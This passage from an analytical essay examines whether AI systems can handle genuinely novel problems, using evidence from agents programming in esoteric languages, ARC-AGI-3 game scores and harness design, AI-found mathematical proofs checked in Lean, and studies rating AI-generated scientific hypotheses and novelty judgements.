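Sharma and colleagues then tried to pass the strategy on to three weaker agents. A written description (use a generator, build reusable parts, test locally) barely helped. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without it. Next they supplied a small library of working helper code, drawn mostly from Opus 4.6's sessions, that contained no solutions to the test problems. Sonnet 4.6 rose to 64, level with Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 mini rose from 5 to 53. Both could use helper code that they couldn't build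 themselves. Haiku 4.5 could hardly use the library and rose only from 4 to 7.

### A detour through Python

The model still has the weakness, even when tools let it work around it. When GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had to write Brainfuck directly, they failed on nearly two thirds of problems that the best models always solve in Python. With tools, the agents succeeded because they no longer had to write Brainfuck by hand and could rely on their strength in a language with hundreds of times as many public projects.

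The harness was only part of the reason for the improvement, though. All six agents could edit files and run code, but Kimi K2.5, which was tested in both studies, solved only 5% of the Brainfuck problems with these tools, up from none without them. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in popular Python projects, it scores 76.8%, close to Opus 4.6's 79.6%. The harness made the detour possible, but the model had to find and build it, and scores on familiar work were a poor guide to which models could.

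This also qualifies the search view, since extra attempts help only if some of them come close. Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom no matter how many times it could run its code. Opus 4.6 solved more of the first 20 Brainfuck problems than Sonnet 4.6 while generating less text. It did better because it found a form of the problem in which its attempts usually worked, and each new problem then took less work.

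To work around an unfamiliar task with tools, a model needs an exact specification of the task, a quick way to test candidate solutions, and something familiar that can express the solution. Many unfamiliar tasks at work, such as writing code in a company's private language, meet these conditions. Other tasks lack one of them. A system that helps to diagnose rare diseases can look up what the model never learned, but it can't quickly test whether its first diagnosis was right.

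### Rare languages that are also hard

Brainfuck is intrinsically harder than Python, and even an experienced programmer with the manual open would write it more slowly. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that their benchmark is hard "by construction", and they rank the languages' strange design above their scarcity as a cause. The drop from 100% to 11% therefore can't be used to measure a frequency effect.

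The agents' scores suggest that difficulty mattered more than rarity, at least among the four languages. Brainfuck has 16 times as many GitHub projects as Whitespace, yet every agent did best or tied for best in Whitespace, and all but Kimi K2.5 did worst or tied for worst in Brainfuck. Four languages are too few to establish a trend, but if frequency determined the scores, we would expect the opposite. Banning metaprogramming also hurt most where programs are long and fragile, which fits the same explanation.

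A cleaner test would use a language that is new to the model but no harder than Python. Sharma and Chopra cite a study by Wang and colleagues that comes closer, using obscure languages derived from Python. In one of them, Pyth, worked examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%, so examples can help when the new form resembles a familiar one.

The confound weakens the original case for a ceiling more than it weakens the later success. If the languages are both rare and hard, an agent that masters them has overcome both difficulties. Targeted training is also an unlikely explanation for the success. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March, too early for either company to have trained its model on a benchmark published that March, and there is little commercial reason to teach a model Befunge-98. Both models may still have seen plenty of esoteric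 code, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the languages were new to them.

### Games with no stated rules

The manual for Brainfuck explains every command, but agents playing ARC-AGI-3 aren't given the rules. Launched in March 2026, ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games in the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests devised by the researcher François Chollet. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, explains that the agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It has to work out what the objects are, what the actions do and what counts as winning.

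The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number that people took on their first try. To score 100%, the agent must finish every level in no more actions than this human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48%.

The best model at launch scored 0.51%. In May, as The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both still below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Then scores jumped:

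| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider's harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December results) | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December results) | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December results) | 81.2 | – |

The September figures come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures the foundation released on 4 December.

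### What a player can remember

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, since the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. They found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

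They changed one setting to keep Sol's reasoning from move to move, and another to summarise old material instead of deleting it, which OpenAI calls compaction. On the public practice games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while it generated a sixth as much text. (The 7.8% comes from a separate set of games that ARC Prize does not publish.) Neither setting is specific to these games, and a person would also play badly if they forgot their reasoning after every move.

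ARC Prize chose a plain harness to make comparisons fair, and the harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses. OpenAI has an interest in disputing a low score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra support its objection. With the provider's harness, which also keeps reasoning and compacts long histories, the score rose by 37 points and the cost fell from about $26,000 to $19,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the most striking result. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort, so remembering the game evidently mattered more than thinking hard about each move.

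Better memory doesn't account for most of the rise. As The Next Web points out, the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which come from the same harness. That gain of 55 points in two months has to come from the model. Many reports instead compare Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which comes from a different harness. Even with both memory settings, Sol scored far below 99.9% on the public games, where its scores were higher.

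A more elaborate harness, built by Zeng and colleagues, did get Sol close. It makes a model write out each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, Sol scored 95% on the public games, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 99%. These scores are somewhat inflated because whenever a game scored below 80, the system replayed it with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the better result. Scores on public games can also mislead, and ARC Prize reports one contestant's warning that these games were a poor guide to the competition leaderboard.

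By September, Astra was doing something similar without that harness. ARC Prize found that it recorded each game's mechanics as logical rules, in its own shorthand, and used them to keep track of the game and plan. Like the coding agents working with Brainfuck, it translated an unfamiliar problem into a notation it could handle well, then checked the translation against what happened. People had to build this technique into the harness in July, but two months later the model was using it unprompted by the harness, so the division of work between a model and its surrounding software can change. A forecast based on what bare models can't do may go out of date either because someone writes better software or because the next model no longer needs it.

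### Adaptation or practice

ARC Prize keeps the test games private, so Astra can't simply have memorised the solutions, but it could have practised on similar games. A company could make thousands of small grid games with hidden rules and use them in reinforcement learning, and outsiders would have no way to know. For a model trained this way, a new game would be another example of a familiar type of task.

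The series has had this problem before. According to *ARC Prize 2025 refinement loops drive AI reasoning progress* (2025), a summary of the foundation's analysis of that year's results, models used the correct colours for ARC puzzles without being told them, a sign that they had trained on ARC data. Specialised work can also raise scores a lot, as it did on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where the best entry in the foundation's contest scored 24% in 2025 and 91% in 2026. Faisal also mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 36% on the contest's public leaderboard. A model that small can't have much general knowledge, so it presumably learned little beyond this type of puzzle.

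If Astra had become much better at adapting to anything new, its other scores should have risen too. Some did, but The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, a broad set of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. That was the same score as the model it replaced, with gains on some tasks and losses on others. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, not even the two that lead the ARC-AGI-3 table, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is evidence against treating a 100% score as a measure of general ability, though it doesn't prove that the models had practised. Office work requires much besides learning new rules, and it rarely provides such quick and clear feedback.

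However, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which is hard to do unless it quickly works out how each game differs from the last. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, called it a "meaningful step change" in solving new environments and in how efficiently a model learns to do so. The foundation still declined to call the model AGI (artificial general intelligence). Gary Marcus, who is more sceptical and has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that he felt vindicated that Astra builds them. But he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects the best results where answers can be verified.

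The harness explains the last 30 to 50 points for the models that ARC Prize tested both ways. The rise from under 1% to between 50% and 81% in the standard harness reflects better models, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of that improvement came from practice on similar games. Practice probably doesn't explain all of it, since strong agents in the programming tests also adapted to languages that companies had little reason to train them on.

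Practice may matter less for forecasts than the argument about it suggests. If a few months of training is enough to master one type of unfamiliar task, companies can do the same for other types, but only those that someone has thought of and for which they can generate examples and check the results automatically.

Every ARC-AGI-3 game also has a designer who knows the rules and has made sure that people can find them. The agent therefore has to discover rules that someone already knows, mostly by combining simple ideas about objects, movement and goals. ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones.

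## What AI proofs and algorithms show about novelty

If nobody has solved a mathematical problem, a model that solves it can't have copied the solution from its training data. Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI, overlooked this condition in October 2025 when he announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that GPT-5 had only found solutions that people had already published. It had retrieved rare items, which is useful, but it hadn't discovered new solutions.

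A discovery also has to be correct, and many of the 2026 results come with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which a computer checks every step. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) noted on 20 November that several AI results without a Lean certificate had to be retracted, but no result with a certificate did. Mathematics therefore has something close to the perfect checker that the search view relies on.

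### Points one unit apart

About 80 years ago, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each point has one neighbour to its right and one above it, which gives about 2n pairs. A finer grid does better. If the spacing is one fifth of a unit, most points are one unit away from 12 others, because five steps along one axis cover the same distance as three steps along one and four along the other. That gives about 6n pairs. By choosing the spacing carefully, as vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, explains, Erdős reached

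n^(1 + c / log log n)

where c is a positive constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the total grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with a counterexample, while the company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Mathematicians with early access examined the argument and tidied it up. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the argument used existing tools, though applying them to this kind of problem was apparently new. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics work, told the magazine that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

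That makes it a new combination, but an important one. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt, the sceptic who came to expect that he would lose his bet on AI mathematics, called it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist, pointed out that the model had used some highly non-trivial mathematics by people. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes him as adding that no human should get credit for the solution itself.

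Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, suspects that people made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If so, most of what they wrote about it presumably pointed the model toward the wrong answer too.

### An algorithm too slow to use

The same thing happened on a larger scale with the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A 3-SAT problem has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether any assignment satisfies every condition. Trying all the assignments takes up to 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case, meaning that for some constant c > 0, every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

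OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments, which is harder than deciding whether one exists. An internal Claude model found the result, and Anthropic formalised it in Lean. Contributors to the preprint server where the paper appeared must disclose how much of a paper they understand, and Anthropic answered "some parts".

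The gain is entirely theoretical. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, by Szeider, uses the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate that the algorithm tries every assignment unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. The result changed mathematical knowledge, because many proofs that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support.

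This case fits poorly with a simple version of the frequency argument. A large body of text assumed the hypothesis, so pretraining data must contain far more sentences that assume it than sentences that deny it. If that imbalance pulled models towards the familiar answer, it did not stop two companies' models from reaching the unfamiliar one on a question that a proof could settle.

### The Riemann hypothesis in two steps

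Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and near a large number x about one number in ln x is prime. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, and proposed that every zero of the function that matters for the primes has a real part of exactly ½. If this is true, the number of primes up to x never differs from the predicted value by much more than √x.

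For over 160 years nobody could show even that the real parts stay below some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI's model did so, with a limit of 7/8, in a 199-page paper that the company released on 6 October. This bounds the error at roughly x^(7/8). There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the new result limits the error in the predicted count to about 10²¹, ignoring slowly growing factors. The full hypothesis would reduce that to about 10¹².

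Number theorists had time to study this weaker "quasi-Riemann" proof before the full one appeared. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof relies on previously hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it partly relied on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), it proves a new sieve (a method of filtering out numbers that can't be prime) and makes two existing methods of comparison compatible.

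On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude and which ran to 17 million lines of Lean. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's statement explaining who did what.

The starting point was a version of the hypothesis, proved long ago, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, constructs a function that is zero many times over at the points being counted, and uses differentiation to track the repeated zeros. But nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so the method had no obvious equivalent for ordinary primes.

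Alpöge proposed joining two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and identified the situation in the real problem that resembled it. This led to chains of theta lifts, known operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one repetition of a zero. Claude suggested that for a sum over numbers up to X, the chain should have √X lifts, or a million for a sum up to a trillion. Alpöge expected that detail alone to astonish mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

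*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how Lean's users checked the proof for several kinds of mistake within a day. They started from a statement of the hypothesis that specialists had already vetted for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Andrew Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules of the code passed.

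### How much people contributed

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have found the proof alone, because Alpöge spent months guiding it. Quanta Magazine also describes this result, unlike other recent ones, as needing its human guide. The evidence supports them. Claude failed when it worked on the hypothesis earlier in the year, although Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a different new result about the zeta function.

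Other results needed far less human help. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results OpenAI released on 6 October came from a single prompt to a single agent. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. It takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices, a combination researchers had wanted for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the three as writing that AI generated all the main ideas, which they then verified and simplified. People mostly checked and wrote up these results, whereas a person chose the direction of the work on the Riemann hypothesis.

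The spanning-tree algorithm is therefore evidence against the claim that a person must always supply the creative step. The weaker claim that people still choose most of the problems is easier to defend. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, takes this position in Long Yun (2026), *数学进入了一个新纪元* ("Mathematics has entered a new era"), saying that AI cannot pose the central questions. These results don't test his claim, because they all answer questions that people asked.

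### New combinations or new concepts

In March, before the Riemann hypothesis was solved, Terence Tao said that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Those options are close to a new concept and a new combination.

Several experts have since favoured the second. James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal for work on prime numbers, told Long that people had run the long, hard part of the race and AI had run the last stretch. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, observed that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Xu Wenqiang, a mathematician at Tsinghua University, said that AI can combine existing knowledge but can't yet have a revolutionary idea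 like Riemann's use of complex analysis to study the primes.

But Xu's example is itself a new combination, because complex analysis (calculus with complex numbers) and the study of primes both existed before Riemann connected them.

Other mathematicians rate the achievement more highly. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) suggests that it may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that no expert expected. That comparison is about surprise, though, and a familiar move in an unfamiliar place can surprise experts as much as a new kind of move.

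Any verdict on the full proof is provisional, because computers can establish that a proof is valid long before anyone can say whether its ideas are new. In the first days after the release, one specialist told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that only the Lean code gave a reason to take it seriously. Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal proof, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

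The best candidate for a new concept comes from a less famous result, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by OpenAI's model. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to get even slightly closer to the best solution than one standard method does. Researchers who prove such theorems use codes, which are redundant ways of writing down a solution so that a few random checks will reveal errors. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, read the proof on the night of its release. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces messages in which she wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a strange recursion and unlike the two codes that specialists would have expected. She also found the paper horribly written and suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

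The code seems to be a new object, and nobody supplied it. Whether it is also a new concept depends on how strictly "new concept" is defined. "Code" was already a standard idea, and Lean can express the proof using definitions that people had already written. The same is true of every proof whose Lean version depends only on Mathlib, as the Riemann proof does. If a concept is new only when it can't be stated in existing terms, no theorem of this kind could contain one, however original the theorem was, and neither could most theorems by people.

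A more useful test is whether other mathematicians adopt the new object because it makes further problems easier. They adopted Cantor's definition of size for that reason. It will take years to find out whether they do the same with the recursive code, and the outcome doesn't depend on how the code was found.

Some other proofs use methods that look old, even where the theorem is astonishing. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Valiant's conjecture that VP and VNP are different, an algebraic relative of the question of whether P equals NP. The determinant and the permanent are two ways of combining the entries of a table of numbers, and the conjecture implies that the permanent, unlike the determinant, is not easy to compute with additions and multiplications. Aaronson says that both proofs compress a calculation in a highly non-trivial way and then finish with diagonalisation, "the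 oldest trick in the book". Cantor made diagonalisation famous in his proof about infinite sets. Neither proof used Geometric Complexity Theory, an elaborate research programme developed for such questions.

The evidence so far suggests that AI proofs and algorithms are mostly new combinations of existing ideas, some deep enough to settle questions that experts thought would need new concepts. This narrows the ceiling view, and what remains of it is less damaging to models than it sounds. Adamczewski and Bloom remark in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper on testing AI with open problems, that solutions to these problems often rearrange existing ideas, and that even a famously difficult one may fall to a small change in a known method.

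### How often models fail

Announcements of solved problems don't show how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom list the weaknesses that Tao identified in this kind of evidence: companies announce successes but not failures, they often leave out the cost, outsiders can't tell how much people helped, and part of the solution may already have been in the literature. When OpenAI published a selection of ten results in August, each for under $2,000 of computing, Willison (2026) noted that the company didn't say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

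A few sources do give the number of problems tried:

| Test | Tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's October release, any progress that it reported | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| The same release, complete solutions only | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| Formal statements of Erdős problems (Tsoukalas and colleagues) | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% |
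| FrontierMath Erdős, each of four other AIs | 68 | 0 | 0% |

The figures for October come from Leech and colleagues, who report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others. Only 42% of the results had complete Lean certificates, so the rest were checked less thoroughly.

FrontierMath Erdős is the most carefully controlled of these tests. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 difficult and interesting ones that were still open in August 2026. Each AI had one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean without human help. The AIs had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier.

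The low scores probably understate what models can do. A model may find a correct argument but use up its budget while translating it into Lean, especially if the argument uses standard theorems that Mathlib lacks. Bloom also chose from the Erdős problems that remained after AI had solved many of the easier ones. The test also predates GPT-6.2 Astra and the Riemann proof.

Scores are much higher on problems that somebody has already solved privately. In the second round of First Proof, a test that uses mathematicians' unpublished results, expert referees passed at least one AI solution for seven of the ten problems. The problems were new to the models, but the mathematicians who contributed them knew that each had a short proof. The gap between 70% and 3% shows how much scores depend on the choice of problems.

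That choice may also explain some of the famous successes. Sutherland told Scientific American that people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and that he expects models to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems. In August, after OpenAI announced which ten problems its model had solved, people got two other models to prove one of the results in an ordinary chat window. Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the obstacle is often just asking the right question.

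The Riemann hypothesis is the strongest evidence against the charge of selection. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that people had named it in advance as a warning sign, so nobody can say a company picked it because it turned out to be easy. It was also one of the most studied problems in mathematics, so it probably hadn't gone unsolved through neglect. Selection can explain why the list of successes looks so uniform, but not the success on its hardest problem.

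### What the successes leave open

Models can solve some problems whose solutions are absent from their data. The argument for the ceiling view requires performance to collapse as occurrences fall to zero, and it didn't collapse here. This is probably because, as the scaling view holds, many of the methods had occurred in the data even though the solution never had.

None of this shows that frequency effects have disappeared. Even a result from a single prompt involves a lot of search. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average October result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues put that very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens, enough for many false starts. OpenAI then published the successes. If the model were much worse with rare methods than with common ones, the effect would show up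 as more failures, which outsiders can't see.

The published total of 372 solved problems out of 4,000 is consistent with a roughly tenfold frequency effect or with none. Suppose half of the problems needed only common methods and half needed a rare one. The model would solve 372 if it solved 17% of the first half (340) and 1.6% of the second (32). It would also solve 372 if it solved 9.3% of each half.

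Telling these cases apart would require the full list of problems, including those the model failed to solve. Mathematicians could judge how hard each problem was and count how often the methods it probably needed appeared in earlier papers. Ideally they would do this before seeing which problems the model had solved, because a method tends to seem obvious once it has worked. OpenAI has the data for such a study, but it has released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

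## Discovery in the empirical sciences

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes biomedical tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. Lean's users checked a 17-million-line proof within a day, but a biologist may need months to find out whether a drug protects a certain kind of cell, and the experiment can still give the wrong answer.

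If the ceiling view is right, AI proposals in the laboratory sciences should cluster around ideas already common in the literature, and neither better models nor more equipment should do much to change this. If the scaling view is right, each new generation of models should produce a larger share of true hypotheses, even if nobody runs more experiments. If the search view is right, progress should be fast where tests are quick and reliable and slow elsewhere, more or less regardless of the model.

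Noisy tests also make the quality of the proposals matter more. Suppose an experiment supports 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, and errors in repeated experiments are independent.

| Share of proposals that are true | Still true after one positive result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% | 80% |

A model that is wrong 999 times out of 1,000 can still be useful if a proof assistant checks its work. But in this laboratory, a positive result for one of that model's ideas would be a false alarm 98% of the time. A person or a program has to choose the few ideas worth testing, so much of the research on AI in science is about how good the ideas are before anyone tests them.

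### How scientists rated AI hypotheses

In the largest such study, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, to judge AI ideas derived from their own papers. A model first extracted each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. Then 26 models, given only the puzzle and the background, proposed hypotheses. Each scientist received five of these to rate for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

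The 19 models that didn't reason before answering tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. The reasoning models proposed a wider range. Despite the paper's title, the researchers could draw no firm conclusion about whether people's ideas are more varied than those of reasoning models.

Bao and colleagues did find a difference in null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. They summarise this by saying that no model proposes null hypotheses spontaneously, but their detailed results show a smaller difference. People rarely propose them, and every model, including two research agents that could search the web, proposed them even less often.

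Published text contains few null results because journals prefer positive ones. The same researchers found that about three quarters of the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 contained no null claim. They add that knowledge of what fails mostly stays in abandoned notebooks and rejected grant applications, which resembles Collins's point about tacit knowledge. This looks like a frequency effect on a whole type of idea. But it is evidence of a habit in the models rather than an inability, since nobody asked them for null hypotheses. A harness could request one for every positive hypothesis.

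The ratings are opinions, and nobody tested the hypotheses. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. A one-point rise in an idea's perceived probability of being true also increased their willingness to adopt it about two and a half times as much as a one-point rise in novelty. A very surprising idea would have struggled to gain this panel's support, whoever proposed it.

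Bao and colleagues also asked three models to rate the hypotheses on the same scales. The correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, so the models' scores accounted for at most 12% of the variation in those ratings. The models gave nearly every hypothesis a middling score.

Automated judges did better when they had to choose between two ideas. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research picked the idea that the scientist considered more novel 61% of the time. This matches the 61% agreement between human peer reviewers of conference papers, which Bao and colleagues use as their benchmark. Their conclusion that automated judges fall short of people is therefore too strong for this format, although they report that rewording the question changed the models' choices. A 14-billion-parameter model they trained on the scientists' ratings reached 69% on novelty in biology, so models can learn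 at least some of the experts' taste from examples.

A separate worry is that AI narrows science as a whole. Requarth (2026), in *AI won't fix a broken system*, describes a *Nature* study of 41 million papers in which scientists who adopted AI published three times as many papers, while the range of topics studied shrank by nearly 5%. However, the papers span four decades, as the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* explains, so much of the AI used in them predates today's language models. The narrowing may come more from scientists moving towards topics with plenty of data than from limits on the ideas a language model can produce.

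### Models as judges of novelty

Many systems that generate research ideas use a language model to discard the unoriginal ones. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They searched peer reviews of papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference for passages about originality. According to *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, a summary from Ai2, the institute that led the study, they collected 154 ideas from top-rated papers whose originality reviewers praised and none disputed, and 145 from bottom-rated papers whose originality reviewers disputed and none praised. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate 154 ideas, giving it only a research area and a request for something novel.

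The researchers assumed that the AI ideas were less novel than the praised human ones. A computer science professor who didn't know which ideas came from AI compared 30 pairs, including 25 that the best judge had got wrong, and preferred the human idea every time.

Six models then judged the ideas under various conditions. The table gives results for two of them on the human ideas, using a score that weights novel and unoriginal ideas equally.

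| Set-up | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.5 | 66.6 |
| No warning against trivial contributions | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Less reasoning | 73.9 | 72.6 |
| With summaries of related work | 80.2 | 72.6 |

Removing one warning from the prompt or reducing the amount of reasoning made Opus worse and GPT-5.4 better. The judges were even less stable when they compared two ideas. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half the pairs and shift its accuracy by over 50 points. Ties counted as failures, so some of that shift may come from ties.

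These ideas were the ones reviewers had rated highest and lowest, so telling them apart should have been relatively easy. Opus 4.6 did reach 88.9 in the standard set-up when the AI ideas replaced the unoriginal human ones. But a laboratory wouldn't know which set-up to trust unless it had a set of ideas that experts had already judged to be novel or not. Even a judge that is right 80–90% of the time would pass far too many unoriginal ideas to pick out a one-in-a-thousand idea, and novelty is only part of what makes an idea worth testing.

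### Predicting which results will arrive

It would also help if a model could predict which lines of research will succeed. Wu, Lu and colleagues tested this in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (May 2026) by turning 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into 17,429 questions for six models. One advance was the finding that a new kind of opioid compound made morphine and fentanyl more effective in mice without worsening the side effects. The models had to say whether this would happen by December 2025, which of four approaches would achieve it, how to design a method, and when the result would appear.

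GPT-5.4 had the best score for identifying approaches. On events after its training data ended, its results were:

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the approach that worked | 79.2% | 25% |
| Say whether the advance would happen | 49.1% | 50% |
| Design a method | 5.0 out of 10 | – |
| Predict the date | 9.5 months too late on average | – |

All six models scored between 45% and 53% on whether an advance would happen. GPT-5.4 also scored only about 50% on events from before its training data ended, so these low scores don't isolate a weakness in prediction. Many of the questions with the answer "no" were slightly altered versions of real findings, such as the opioid result without the benefit, so answering them requires very precise knowledge. A claim also seems to count as false when the original paper found something else, even though another laboratory might have confirmed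 it.

Selection also partly explains the late dates. The collection includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster who made reasonable allowance for delays would look too pessimistic.

Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same background evidence on 100 advances in AI. People were 73% accurate at judging whether an advance would happen, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, and chose the right approach 67% of the time, compared with 40%. However, GPT-4o is an old model that trailed GPT-5.4 by 26 points on choosing approaches in the main test. The participants answered after the events, and the only safeguard against prior knowledge was an instruction to skip any advances they recognised.

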